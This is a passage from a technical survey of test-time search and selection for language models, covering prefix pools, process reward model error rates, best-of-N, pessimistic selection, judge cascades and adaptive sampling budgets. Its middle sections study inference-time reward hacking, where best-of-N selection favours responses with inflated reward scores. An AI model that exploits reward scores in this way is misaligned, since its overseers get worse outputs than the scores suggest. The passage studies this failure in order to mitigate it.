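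Requiring a limited error at every prefix is demanding because it rules out any value model that scores a promising prefix near zero, the kind of error most likely to cause a wrongful discard. A second theorem requires only a limited average error over the prefixes of good responses and does not require the exact final reward, but its guarantee is much weaker. For all but a share δ of the intended distribution, VGB produces each response at least δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) times as often as intended. With H = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, this bound allows a good response to be 19,200 times rarer than intended. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that some more familiar conditions, including a limit on the average squared error of log-values, are not enough for any efficient algorithm.

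VGB samples responses rather than searching for the best one, so finding the best would still require running it several times and choosing. The experiments are small. When a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote test cases, VGB matched the intended distribution of lengths better than the one-way method (an error of 70 against 92) but was no better on the types of object in the tests. The theorems do not cover the version used in the experiments, which stops at the first finished response it reaches. Most of the gains required extra computation.

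### Why a pool of old prefixes is not enough

VGB goes back one token at a time. Tran and colleagues keep earlier prefixes in a pool so that a search can jump directly to any of them. They argue that a PRM's mistakes are especially harmful when pruning is permanent. The labels used to train a PRM often come from a stronger model finishing the solution, so the PRM may give a high score to a prefix that only the stronger model can complete and too low a score to one that the model in use could complete.

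The pool grows by N prefixes per round, so with N = 8 it holds about 240 after 30 rounds. Tran and colleagues show that the obvious rule, extending the M highest-scoring prefixes in the pool at each round, never goes back to an older prefix. Say the pool contains X with a score of 0.9 and Y with 0.8, and the search extends one prefix per round. It extends X, and the new prefixes score 0.3 and 0.2. X still has the highest score in the pool, so the search extends it again. The search extends Y only if something removes X from the pool.

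The same argument holds for any M. The prefixes chosen in the last selection are all still in the pool, and they scored at least as high as every prefix that was passed over. Apart from ties, the next selection therefore comes from them and their continuations. A\* avoids this by removing a node from the open list once it has expanded it, and it reopens the node only after finding a shorter route. A language model can write a different continuation each time it extends X, which is some reason to leave X in the pool, but a strict ranking then selects X every time.

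### Random subpools

Subpool Selection fixes this by drawing a random fraction of the pool at each round and extending the best M prefixes in it. The fraction equals the average PRM score of the whole pool, so if the average is 0.6, the search considers 60% of the prefixes. When scores are low, it draws a smaller fraction, which is less likely to include the same few top-scoring prefixes.

With a pool of 100 prefixes, a subpool of 50, and M = 8, a strict ranking would never choose the prefix ranked 20th. With random subpools, that prefix has about an 8% chance in each round, because it must be in the subpool and at least 12 of the 19 prefixes above it must be left out. If its rank stayed the same, it would have a better than even chance of being extended within ten rounds.

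Random subpools help with moderate ranking errors, but they still cannot keep a prefix that the PRM badly underrates. A prefix chosen from a subpool of 50 must rank above at least 42 others, so the 42 lowest-ranked prefixes in the whole pool cannot be selected in that round.

A second method, Power Backtrack SMC, applies the pool to particle filtering. It raises the PRM scores to a power that increases during the search, so the random choice of prefixes increasingly favors those with high scores. Any prefix in the pool can be chosen, but the method also resamples the old prefixes each round and may lose some by chance. Tran and colleagues prove that with enough samples the results converge to a distribution defined by the PRM's scores, which favors wrong solutions if the PRM scores them higher.

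### Measured gains and overheads

The table gives averages over the four problem sets for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Method | New prefixes per round | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 32 | 52.1% | 35,254 |
| Pool with strict ranking | 8 | 51.6% | 18,497 |
| Pool with random subpools | 8 | 54.7% | 16,314 |
| Particle filtering with powered scores, no pool | 16 | 51.1% | 17,358 |
| Power Backtrack SMC | 8 | 53.8% | 17,266 |

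The most informative comparisons are between methods that used similar numbers of tokens. Replacing the strict ranking with random subpools added 3.1 points, and adding a pool to particle filtering with powered scores added 2.7. The strict-ranking pool did no better than ordinary beam search, as expected from the argument about X and Y, though it used about half as many tokens.

The comparison with beam search mixes the effect of the pool with that of a smaller search. Averaged over three language models, random subpools used 49.4% fewer tokens and Power Backtrack SMC used 36.7% fewer, but the baselines generated four times as many prefixes per round. Tran and colleagues varied the number of prefixes from 4 to 64 on MATH500 and found that the pool methods were often more accurate when using a similar number of tokens, so the smaller search doesn't explain the whole gain.

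The average also gives small problem sets as much weight as large ones. Random subpools beat beam search by 1.6 points on the 500 problems of MATH500 and by 5.5 points, or about two of 40 problems, on AMC23. On AIME24, which has 30 problems, the two methods tied at 20.0%. None of these figures measures how often the search went back to a correct path it would otherwise have lost. Counting that would require finishing each partial path repeatedly, as Yu and colleagues did to identify valid paths.

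Returning to an old prefix takes extra computation because the graphics processor holds intermediate results only for the newest prefixes. The pool stores older ones as plain text with their scores, so the model has to process that text again. Storing them this way keeps memory use from growing with the pool, but the reprocessing adds roughly 10% to the running time compared with beam search. With 8 prefixes per round instead of 32, the pool methods were still about 2.5 times faster overall.

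## Whether discarding a good response is worse than selecting a bad one

Selecting a bad response seems worse than discarding a good one, because the bad response reaches the user, whereas a system that discards a good response may still find another. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this intuition in a theorem about best-of-N and argues that developers should concentrate on reducing false positives. The argument is strongest for the final choice among many complete responses. It is weaker for a filter that runs before a full evaluator, because the evaluator can reject bad responses that the filter lets through but can't recover good ones that the filter discards.

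### The best-of-N theorem

Suppose a language model writes N independent, complete responses, each correct with probability p and otherwise incorrect. A scorer accepts each incorrect response with probability α (the false-positive rate) and rejects each correct one with probability β (the false-negative rate). The system then returns one of the accepted responses at random.

The scorer accepts any given response with probability q = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α, and a share p(1 − β)/q of the accepted responses are correct. As N grows, the chance that the scorer accepts nothing, (1 − q)^N, shrinks to zero, so the success rate tends to p(1 − β)/q. The theorem covers two cases:

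- If β = 0 and α > 0, the limit is p/(p + (1 − p)α), which is below 1.
- If α = 0 and β < 1, the limit is 1.

If each sampled response has a 0.3 chance of being correct, a false-positive rate of 0.69 caps success at 0.38, and a rate of 0.47 caps it at 0.48, however many samples are drawn. False negatives alone only increase the number of samples needed. For a 95% chance of accepting at least one correct response, the system needs 9 samples if the false-negative rate is 0, 19 if it is 0.5 and 99 if it is 0.9.

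Real scorers make both errors, and then false negatives lower the cap too. The cap depends on α/(1 − β), so a scorer that rejects half of the correct responses must also halve its false positives to keep the same cap. The table applies the formula to error rates on PRMBench, a test of whether scorers can tell correct reasoning steps from incorrect ones:

| Scorer | Incorrect steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | Cap at p = 0.3 |
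|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 78.8% | 4.5% | 0.34 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 69.3% | 4.3% | 0.37 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 49.1% | 16.7% | 0.42 |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 17.1% | 0.46 |
| GenPRM-7B | 26.1% | 47.8% | 0.46 |

Agrawal and colleagues made PRISM by retraining Qwen-PRM-7B on pairs of next steps to score the correct step above the incorrect one. This cut false positives by a third but tripled false negatives, and the increase in false negatives offset about a quarter of the improvement in the cap.

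GenPRM-7B rejects nearly half of all correct steps and is still tied for the highest cap. But these rates are per step, while the theorem is about whole responses. Suppose a scorer must accept all ten steps of a response, its errors are independent, and each incorrect response has one bad step. The caps in the table would stay the same, but GenPRM-7B would accept a correct response only 0.15% of the time. It would need about 1,000 samples to accept any response, while Qwen-PRM-7B would need two, so rejecting correct steps can make sampling about 500 times slower.

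### Thresholds and rankings

A high false-negative rate is less alarming in most systems because they keep the highest-scoring candidates instead of requiring every step to pass a threshold. A scorer that rates everything too low rejects many correct steps at a fixed threshold but can still rank candidates correctly. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested two strict PRMs, which recognised only 35% and 38% of correct steps, and three lenient ones, which recognised at least 96%. When each PRM was used to choose among 64 solutions per MATH500 problem, the strict ones reached 75.4% and 77.8% accuracy, and the lenient ones ranged from 71.2% to 77.6%. The strict PRMs also did no worse than the lenient ones when choosing among eight continuations at each step.

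False-positive rates have the same limitation. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that if the system returns the highest-scoring response, its success rate approaches the share of correct responses at the top of the score range as more responses are sampled. A scorer with α = 0.69 at its usual threshold could still be right about 90% of its highest scores, and the cap would then be about 0.9. The highest-scoring response can also be less accurate than an average accepted one. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, choosing the response with the highest combined score from many scorers gave about 43% accuracy, while picking at random among responses accepted by a single language-model judge gave 46% to 49%.

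### When a discard does lasting harm

The theorem describes the limit as N goes to infinity, but many systems can make only a few attempts. Iyengar shows that false positives reduce the success rate by at most N times their average rate, α. With four samples and α = 1%, that is at most 4 percentage points. If each of the four samples has a p = 0.3 chance of being correct, rejecting half of the correct responses lowers the chance of accepting a correct one from 76% to 48%.

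On SWE-bench Verified, where software agents fix bugs in existing programs, one attempt per bug succeeded 32.5% of the time. When a language model checked each fix and rejected those it scored below 0.5, success fell to 25.1%, because the model rejected correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar's planner used no check when the agent had one attempt, a lenient check when it had two, and a stricter check when it had four or more.

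Independence also fails when a system prunes unfinished responses. Dropping a prefix removes all its continuations, and if it was the only prefix that could lead to a correct answer, sampling more from the others doesn't help. If a search drops every viable prefix on 20% of problems, its success rate cannot exceed 80%. This limit is as strict as the one from false positives. In the beam searches that Yu, Li and Wang studied, such pruning caused most of the failures. Agrawal and colleagues say a false negative makes the system explore more, but ordinary beam search cannot return to a prefix it has dropped.

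When the beam has a fixed number of places, discarding a good prefix and keeping a bad one are often the same event, because the search drops the good prefix when it rates worse ones higher. This may explain why PRISM improved guided beam search even though it rejects more correct steps. PRISM is trained to rank competing steps, and their order matters more here than either error rate.

The evidence from training is mixed. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced Qwen-PRM-7B with PRISM to train a small model by reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 31.2% to 42.5% on GSM8K but fell slightly on two other benchmarks. But *TinyV* (2025), also on reinforcement learning for mathematics, reports that reducing a checker's false negatives sped up training and improved the final model.

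Quality is also usually a matter of degree. In the earlier four-response example, discarding A lowers the result by only one point because B is nearly as good, while returning D lowers it by six. So selecting a bad response is often a worse single mistake than discarding a good one. But if a scorer rejects every response worth more than 8 because such responses look unusual, drawing more samples brings the result closer to 8 but never above it.

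### Good responses that a scorer underrates every time

Suppose a scorer has no false positives and rejects 10% of correct responses. If it rejects them at random, 64 samples almost guarantee success when each sample has a 30% chance of being correct. If it instead rejects every correct response on one prompt in ten and none on the rest, its average false-negative rate is still 10%, but the success rate cannot exceed 90%.

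Drawing more samples can make this worse when the system ranks responses. Suppose 10% of responses are correct but terse, 50% are wrong but detailed, and the rest are wrong and score lowest. The scorer always ranks the detailed ones highest. A single sample is correct 10% of the time, but with ten samples, the system returns a correct response only if none of them is detailed, which happens less than 0.1% of the time.

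The clearest evidence of such a blind spot concerns solutions that make a mistake and then correct it. Yang and colleagues collected solutions with correct final answers and sorted them by whether every step was right or the solution had recovered from an error. They then measured how often each PRM judged the solution correct:

| PRM | Every step right | Mistake later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
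| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

The training labels are a likely cause. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses a common definition under which a prefix is erroneous if it contains any logical error, so once one prefix is erroneous, every longer one is too. A scorer that learned this definition perfectly would still mark a response as erroneous after it corrected its mistake. Its scores would never rise as a response grew, which consistency requires, but they would not be upper bounds on the final result.

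Yang and colleagues instead mark a later step as correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach. A PRM trained on these labels chose a correct answer from 64 solutions on 81.6% of MATH500 problems, 3.8 points above the next best PRM. These labels help only if the response is kept until the correction, because a PRM applied right after the mistake has only a flawed opening to score.

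As mentioned earlier, labels that come from a language model finishing the solution depend on which model is used. When Yang and colleagues compared two such models, the labels agreed on only 79% of steps, and less often on longer solutions.

Length is another possible source of bias. Correct responses were shorter than incorrect ones in every workload that *Give Up to Get More* (2026) tested, so a scorer that rewards length would tend to favour incorrect responses. Some of this difference arises because hard problems produce both longer responses and more failures, so the difference may be smaller among responses to the same prompt.

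In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), a reward model ranked a short, correct response 976th of 1,000 on a question about how many rodents a pet shop had. On another question, it gave first place to a long response with a wrong answer. Nearly any filter would have dropped the short response, but this may have done no harm, since the question was easy and many of the other responses were probably correct too.

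Discarding a good response is more likely to cause harm on hard prompts, where correct responses are scarce. The checker in the SWE-bench experiment was more lenient on easy bugs, so it was probably more likely to reject a correct fix for a hard one.

### How more samples can lower true quality

When the full evaluator is a reward model, it has errors of its own. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how these errors affect best-of-N. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error over the responses that the language model ordinarily writes. The expected error on the returned response can be much larger:

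1. Best-of-N can return a response only if it has drawn it. The chance that N draws include a given response is at most N times the chance that one draw produces it.
2. The mean squared error over returned responses is therefore at most Nε².
3. The average absolute error is at most the square root of this, √N × ε.

Their bound on regret, measured in true quality, has two parts. The first is roughly C/N, where C measures how rarely the language model writes good responses, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is √N × ε, which grows with N. They also construct cases where regret grows at the rate √N × ε, so the second part is not merely an artifact of the proof.

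For example, suppose a language model writes a good response worth 0.9 in 5% of cases and a worthless one in 0.1%. All its other responses are worth 0.5. The reward model scores everything exactly, except that it gives the worthless response a 1. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.03, but best-of-N behaves like this:

| N | Chance of drawing the worthless response | Average true quality returned |
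|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.65 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 0.00 |

If this reward model is F, a cheap filter that drops the worthless response makes a wrongful discard, with a regret of 0.1 on F's scale, but the user gains 0.9 in true quality. Discarding the top-scored response helps when F scored it too high, and a filter is most likely to help in this way if its errors differ from F's.

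Suppose P and F each accept every correct response and half of the incorrect ones. With p = 0.3, requiring both to accept gives a cap of 0.63 if their errors are independent, but 0.46 if they accept the same incorrect responses. Shared errors seem to be common. Iyengar found that at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems.

Average quality can also rise while bad selections become more frequent. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) trained a reward model to judge whether a response was acceptable as well as which response was better. They tested it on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the standard. As the number of candidate responses (N) rose from 1 to 32, average quality improved, but the number of unacceptable responses that the reward model approved rose from 104 to 210.

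They then generated the responses in two batches of 16, stopping after the first if its best response passed a strict threshold. Wrong approvals fell to 63, while average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1. Missing a better response in the second batch did little harm because a good one was usually already available.

### Distrusting unusual responses

Since the danger comes from rare responses with inflated scores, one remedy is to limit how strongly selection favours any response. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes tuning the strength of selection instead of always taking the highest-scoring response. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a similar idea on models that control robots. With 75 candidate actions, drawing one at random, with higher odds for higher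 scores, helped modestly, but no single setting was best for both safety and task completion.

Huang and colleagues' method, inference-time pessimism, multiplies the probability of each response by max(0, (r − λ)/β), where r is the reward score, β is now a setting that controls caution, and λ is the value that makes the new probabilities sum to one. In the example above, β = 0.01 gives λ = 0.71. The method returns a good response 97% of the time and the worthless one 3% of the time, for an average quality of 0.87. Once N is large enough to carry out the method, drawing more samples doesn't change these results, because the multiplier doesn't depend on N.

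In the experiments, Phi-3-Mini, a small model, generated 8,192 responses to each problem. On GSM8K with a weak reward model, best-of-N was 5.6% less accurate than a single response, while pessimism was 0.9% more accurate. With a stronger reward model, both methods improved accuracy by about 12%. These results use the best value of β for each case, which a designer wouldn't know in advance.

The same limit applies when a rare response's score is accurate. If the response that scored 1 had really been worth 1, best-of-10,000 would almost always have returned it, while pessimism would have returned it 3% of the time. The reward scores and probabilities are the same whether or not the score is accurate, so no rule that relies on them alone can do well in both cases. Yu, Wu and Block similarly criticise the method as too conservative because it penalises all unusual responses equally.

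Their alternative estimates how unfamiliar each response is to the reward model. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. It does this badly on unfamiliar text, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward score. They tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training the network only on GSM8K problems:

| Accuracy | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
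|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone, at the best N | 79.3% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| Reward alone, at N = 512 | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty, at N = 512 | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone, at N = 512 | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty recovered most or all of the loss on the two mathematics sets and over half of it on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. On the two sets that the network had not trained on, ignoring the reward score worked even better. Part of the benefit may come from formatting. The prompts asked for the final answer in a fixed format, and the long response that had ranked first didn't follow it. With the penalty, the long response fell to 996th. The short response about rodents, a good one that the reward model had underrated, rose from 976th to first because it was familiar.

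A penalty for unfamiliarity would make a good response in an unfamiliar style lose. Yu, Wu and Block prove that, under certain conditions, the penalty beats best-of-N as N grows, but their theorem assumes that true quality depends only on features the reward model already scores correctly. Unfamiliar features then never make a response better, so penalizing them does little harm. The assumption is plausible for school mathematics in a set format. It is much less plausible for an original proof or an unusual program design, where the best response may be good because of something rare in the reward model's training data.

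Pessimism is also the opposite of admissibility, because it ranks responses by a low estimate of their quality, while a safe discard requires an upper bound. Suppose F has scored one response at 8, and P gives an unfamiliar response a 7 that could be wrong by 3 in either direction. If the system must choose now, the response with the 8 is the cautious choice, since the other could be worth only 4. If it can still run another full evaluation, it should keep the unfamiliar response, which could be worth 10.

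## Cost against accuracy in choosing how much to discard

A filter saves full evaluations, but the system still has to generate and score every response that it drops. Let g be the cost of generating one response, c the cost of scoring it with P, and C the cost of running F on it. A system that generates N responses and fully evaluates k of them spends

N(g + c) + kC.

Running F on all N responses costs N(g + C), so for the same N the filter saves (N − k)C − Nc. But a designer could also save money by generating fewer responses and running F on all of them, so a fair test of whether the filter is worth having compares the two methods at the same budget and lets N differ.

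### The same budget with and without a filter

In the normal model with ρ = 0.5, suppose P costs c = 0.05 per response, F costs C = 1, and generation is free. A filter that keeps 10 of 100 responses then costs 100 × 0.05 + 10 = 15, and the best surviving response has an expected F score about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. Without a filter, the same budget covers 15 full evaluations, and the best of those 15 responses has an expected score 1.74 standard deviations above the mean. The filter gives a much better result, although it discards the best of its 100 responses about half the time.

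If generating a response costs as much as fully evaluating it, the filter costs 115. The same money buys 57 unfiltered responses at 2 each, with an expected best of 2.30, so the filter's advantage has gone:

| Generation cost (g) | Budget | Unfiltered responses | Expected best with filter | Expected best without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 | 2.25 | 1.74 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 22 | 2.25 | 1.91 |
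| 0.5 | 65 | 43 | 2.25 | 2.19 |
| 0.7 | 85 | 50 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 115 | 57 | 2.25 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 515 | 85 | 2.25 | 2.45 |

A filter saves money only on evaluation, so it can't help much when most of the cost is generation. But the comparison at g = 1 also understates how well a filter can do, because keeping 10 of 100 responses is a poor choice at that price. Keeping 35 of 76 costs the same 115 and gives an expected best of about 2.37, slightly better than no filter. When responses are expensive to produce, it makes sense to discard a smaller share.

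Early rejection saves compute on generation as well as evaluation. Suppose P scores only the first quarter of each response and still has a correlation of 0.5 with F, as the √(τ/L) model predicts. With g = 1, the total compute is 100 × (0.25 + 0.05) to generate and score the openings plus 10 × (0.75 + 1) to finish and evaluate the survivors, or 47.5. The same compute is enough for only 23 unfiltered responses, with an expected best of 1.93, so the filter is again well ahead.

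### Lazy evaluation in A\*

A system can also avoid some slow evaluations by postponing them. *MAXSAT Heuristics for Cost Optimal Planning* (Zhang and Bacchus, 2012) applies this technique to a heuristic that requires solving an optimisation problem for each estimate. In several planning domains, the resulting planner found optimal plans faster than one using LM-cut, a strong heuristic that takes less computation.

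Tolpin, Beja and colleagues (2013) analyse the technique under the name Lazy A\* in *Towards Rational Deployment of Multiple Heuristics in A\**. Suppose a planner has a fast admissible heuristic h₁ and a slower, usually more accurate one, h₂. Lazy A\* computes only h₁ for each new node and puts the node on the open list, whereas the obvious approach computes both heuristics immediately and uses the higher value. If the node reaches the top of the list, Lazy A\* computes h₂ and puts the node back with the higher of the two estimates. It expands the node only if the node reaches the top again.

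Apart from ties, Lazy A\* expands the same nodes as the obvious approach. It saves time on nodes that never reach the top of the open list. If the best solution has an f of 20 and h₁ already gives a node an f of 22, the search finishes without computing h₂ for that node.

Tolpin and colleagues then went further and let the search skip h₂ even for some nodes at the top. Computing h₂ helps only if it shows that the search needn't expand the node. Let p be the probability of that, b the number of children the node would have, and t₁ and t₂ the times the two heuristics take. When heuristics account for nearly all the running time, their rule computes h₂ if

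t₂/t₁ < pb/(1 − pb),

and always computes it if pb is at least 1. In their planning experiments h₂ took 8.36 times as long as h₁, so a node with three children needs p to be above about 0.30. The rule assumes that the search will never skip h₂ again, which is false but makes the calculation simple.

The gains were useful but modest. Within five minutes per problem, computing both heuristics at every node solved 722 problems, Lazy A\* solved 747, and the version that skips solved 750. On average, Lazy A\* avoided computing h₂ on 27% of nodes, and the skipping version avoided it on 34%. On a sliding-tile puzzle where moving a tile costs the number printed on it, one setting of the skipping version generated 45% more nodes than Lazy A\* but computed h₂ 71% less often and took a little over half the time. On the ordinary version of the puzzle, Lazy A\* saved essentially nothing.

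For reward scores, an admissible scorer can serve as h₁ and F as h₂, which gives the safe-discard procedure from the earlier four-response example. Most cheap reward scorers provide no upper bound, so systems that use them need another way to decide when a scorer's judgment is good enough.

### Cascades of judges

One common answer is a cascade, in which the system accepts the cheap judge's verdict on two responses if that judge is confident enough and otherwise asks a more expensive judge. If the cheap judge costs c per comparison, the expensive judge costs C, and the system escalates a share e of comparisons, the average cost is c + eC, so the cascade saves money only if e is below 1 − c/C. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a first judge that performs near chance escalates 90% to 100% of cases, even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated, which removes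 the saving.

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) choose the confidence threshold so that the accepted verdicts come with a guarantee on how often they disagree with people. They start with a very high threshold and lower it gradually. At each value, they count the judge's disagreements with people on the calibration pairs it would accept, and calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. They stop when that limit reaches the rate they are willing to tolerate. With no disagreements among 22 accepted pairs, for instance, the 90% upper limit is about 10%.

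The cascade ran from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, all now old models. Its target was 85% agreement with human choices on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. It met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, and GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the accepted judgments. But it left 37% of the pairs unjudged because even GPT-4's confidence was too low.

The savings also depend on the baseline. Jung and colleagues measure confidence by prompting each judge several times with examples from different human annotators and checking whether the verdicts agree. With five such prompts, the cascade cost 43% less than GPT-4 with the same five prompts, but 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once. With one prompt, the cascade cost about a third less than a single GPT-4 call and judged 61% of pairs.

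*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) reports similar guarantees for newer cascades. Its two-stage cascades met their agreement targets in 91% to 95% of runs, and its three-stage cascades used the strongest judge for fewer than 30% of cases.

The price difference between judges has since grown much larger. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used it as the first judge in a cascade with GPT-6 Astra, which cost 277 times as much per judgment. With a threshold fixed in advance, the cascade escalated 31% of 1,610 pairs to GPT-6 Astra. It was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41% as much.

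How much a cascade saves depends heavily on the task. Li and colleagues' cascade escalated 25% of pairs on RewardBench, a general test of preferences, but 65% on JudgeBench, where the judge often has to work out whether mathematics or code is correct. On two new sets of difficult problems, Jev alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. The cascade matched GPT-6 by escalating 74% of pairs, which saved only a quarter of the fee.

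GPT-5.6 Sol would also have been a better judge to compare against than GPT-6. On the pooled public tests, it was 1.1 points more accurate at half the fee, so switching judges would have captured much of the cascade's saving without a cascade.

Picking the threshold that looked best on about 100 labelled pairs left a 45% chance of losing more than two points of accuracy. Using a cautious lower limit on accuracy instead reduced this chance to about 5%. Confidence was also less informative when the wrong response was written in a more elaborate style, which is a worrying weakness in a filter meant to find the best response.

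### Errors that two judges share

Escalation improves accuracy only if the second judge is right where the first is wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with three inexpensive language-model judges on 5,003 judgments that people had also made. When Jev was confidently wrong, the other judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Even with thresholds chosen using the correct answers, no cascade from Jev to these judges beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated the errors.

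This is compatible with the findings of Li and colleagues, whose second judge was much stronger and whose harder tasks had answers it could work out. Rao and Callison-Burch mostly used judgments of degree, such as essay quality, where more reasoning may not help.

Errors that P and F share also don't show up in a filter's own statistics. If both give a good response a low score, the measured survival probability can look excellent while the user gets a worse response. Only human judgments or some other independent check can reveal the loss.

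A guarantee about accuracy on pairs also gives little assurance that the best response in a large batch will survive. In a knockout tournament of 64 responses, the best one has to win six comparisons. If each verdict is right 85% of the time and errors are independent, it wins all six only 38% of the time. The real figure could be higher, since an outstanding response should be easier to recognise, or lower if the judge is biased against something about it.

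### Different budgets for different prompts

A fixed N or k uses the same amount of computation on every prompt, even when later responses would be no better than the first few. *ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) gives an example with 50 responses to divide between two prompts. Each response succeeds with probability 0.95 on the first prompt and 0.05 on the second. Giving each prompt 25 responses solves 1.72 prompts on average. Giving each 10, then giving the other 30 to whichever prompt has no success yet, solves 1.87.

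Their method extends this to ordinary reward scores:

1. Generate the same number of responses to every prompt in a batch and score them.
2. Use those scores to estimate the distribution of rewards for each prompt.
3. Calculate how much one more response would be expected to raise each prompt's best score.
4. Give the next response to the prompt with the largest expected gain, and repeat until the budget runs out.

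Each extra response raises the expected best score by less than the one before, so this greedy rule is optimal if the estimated distributions are right. The language model can generate all the extra responses together, so the method adds only one round of waiting.

With five prompts and an average of 120 responses each, the adaptive method beat an equal split in 54% to 62% of trials on the median batch, depending on the models. An equal split needed a budget at least 20% larger to match it. The gain is modest partly because the first step uses three-quarters of the budget. Larger batches helped because they have more prompts to divide the budget among, while a system that handles one prompt at a time gets no benefit.

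The number of full evaluations can vary in the same way. A filter with a margin, such as the conformal one described earlier, sends few responses to F when one scores far above the rest and many when the scores are close.

When answers are either right or wrong, the number of samples can depend on the predicted chance p that a sample is correct. The number needed is the smallest n for which 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ T, where T is the desired chance of at least one correct answer. For T = 99%, a prompt with p = 0.9 needs 2 samples, one with p = 0.5 needs 7, and one with p = 0.1 needs 44.

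This rule is very sensitive to overestimates. If a PRM predicts 0.9 when the truth is 0.5, the system stops after two samples and has a 75% chance of success instead of 99%. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) reports severe overestimates on hard problems. When a strong open PRM scored six models' solutions to AIME mathematics competition problems, its predictions missed the observed success rates by an average of 0.56 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the scores were uniformly high, the rule gave nearly every problem the same budget, although it is meant to adapt the budget to each problem.

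Ma and colleagues trained a correction that predicts a whole distribution for p. On AIME, which they had not used for training, this reduced the average error to between 0.09 and 0.42, and the budgets began to vary sensibly. The number of samples needed depends on the shape of the distribution as well as its average. If p is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, its average is 0.5, and the simple rule would draw 7 samples. But a 99% chance of at least one success takes 38, because nearly all the risk of failure comes from the case where p is 0.1.

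### PRMs that estimate their own reliability

BetaPRM, the PRM in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, outputs a predicted chance of success μ for each step and a concentration κ that expresses how reliable the prediction is. The prediction's uncertainty is σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)), so a prediction of 0.7 has a σ of 0.26 if κ is 2 and 0.06 if κ is 50. The training data records how many of 16 continuations from each prefix reached the right answer. BetaPRM is trained to assign high probability to that count, while an ordinary PRM is trained to match the success rate as if it were exact.

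The paper uses σ to decide when to stop sampling. The system generates solutions in small batches and gives each one a lower and an upper limit. It stops when the leading solution's lower limit is above the upper limit of every other solution. Otherwise, it takes the other solution with the highest upper limit, goes back to a weak or uncertain step, and writes new continuations from there. This resembles the safe discard rule but uses estimated limits instead of proven ones.

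The method used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than best-of-16 with the same PRM on four sets of visual reasoning problems, and its accuracy was 0.7 to 2.0 points higher. Without early stopping, it saved fewer tokens and was usually slightly less accurate than best-of-16, perhaps because the extra candidates gave an imperfect scorer more chances to rank a wrong answer first.

It is less clear that the reliability estimate deserves the credit for the savings. The paper also ran the method with an ordinary PRM and no uncertainty estimate. Here are the results for one of the two base models:

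| Problem set | Ordinary PRM, best-of-16 | Ordinary PRM, adaptive | Fewer tokens | BetaPRM, adaptive | Fewer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 21.4% | 21.4% | 47% | 26.0% | 30% |
| OlympiadBench | 11.3% | 14.7% | 54% | 16.7% | 17% |
| MathVerse | 42.8% | 43.0% | 40% | 45.6% | 34% |
| MathVista | 57.6% | 58.8% | 36% | 62.1% | 30% |

The paper describes the version without uncertainty as saving computation but clearly losing accuracy. That is true relative to BetaPRM, but the ordinary PRM lost no accuracy relative to its own best-of-16 and saved more tokens. So most of BetaPRM's advantage seems to come from choosing better solutions, and adaptive stopping works reasonably well even without a reliability estimate.

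In tests by Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), reported in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, BetaPRM's predicted success rates were slightly further from the observed ones than an ordinary PRM's (average calibration error of 0.286 against 0.257), though it still chose slightly better solutions. They argue that BetaPRM's uncertainty accounts for gaps in training but not for the optimism, mentioned earlier, of a PRM whose training continuations came from a stronger model.

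Their own PRM combines several predictions and gives more weight to the low ones. This reduced the calibration error to 0.186 and raised best-of-16 accuracy to 56.5%, compared with 55.7% for BetaPRM and 55.0% for the ordinary PRM. Like the pessimistic methods in the previous section, the correction is better suited to choosing the final solution than to pruning.

### Auditing the discarded candidates

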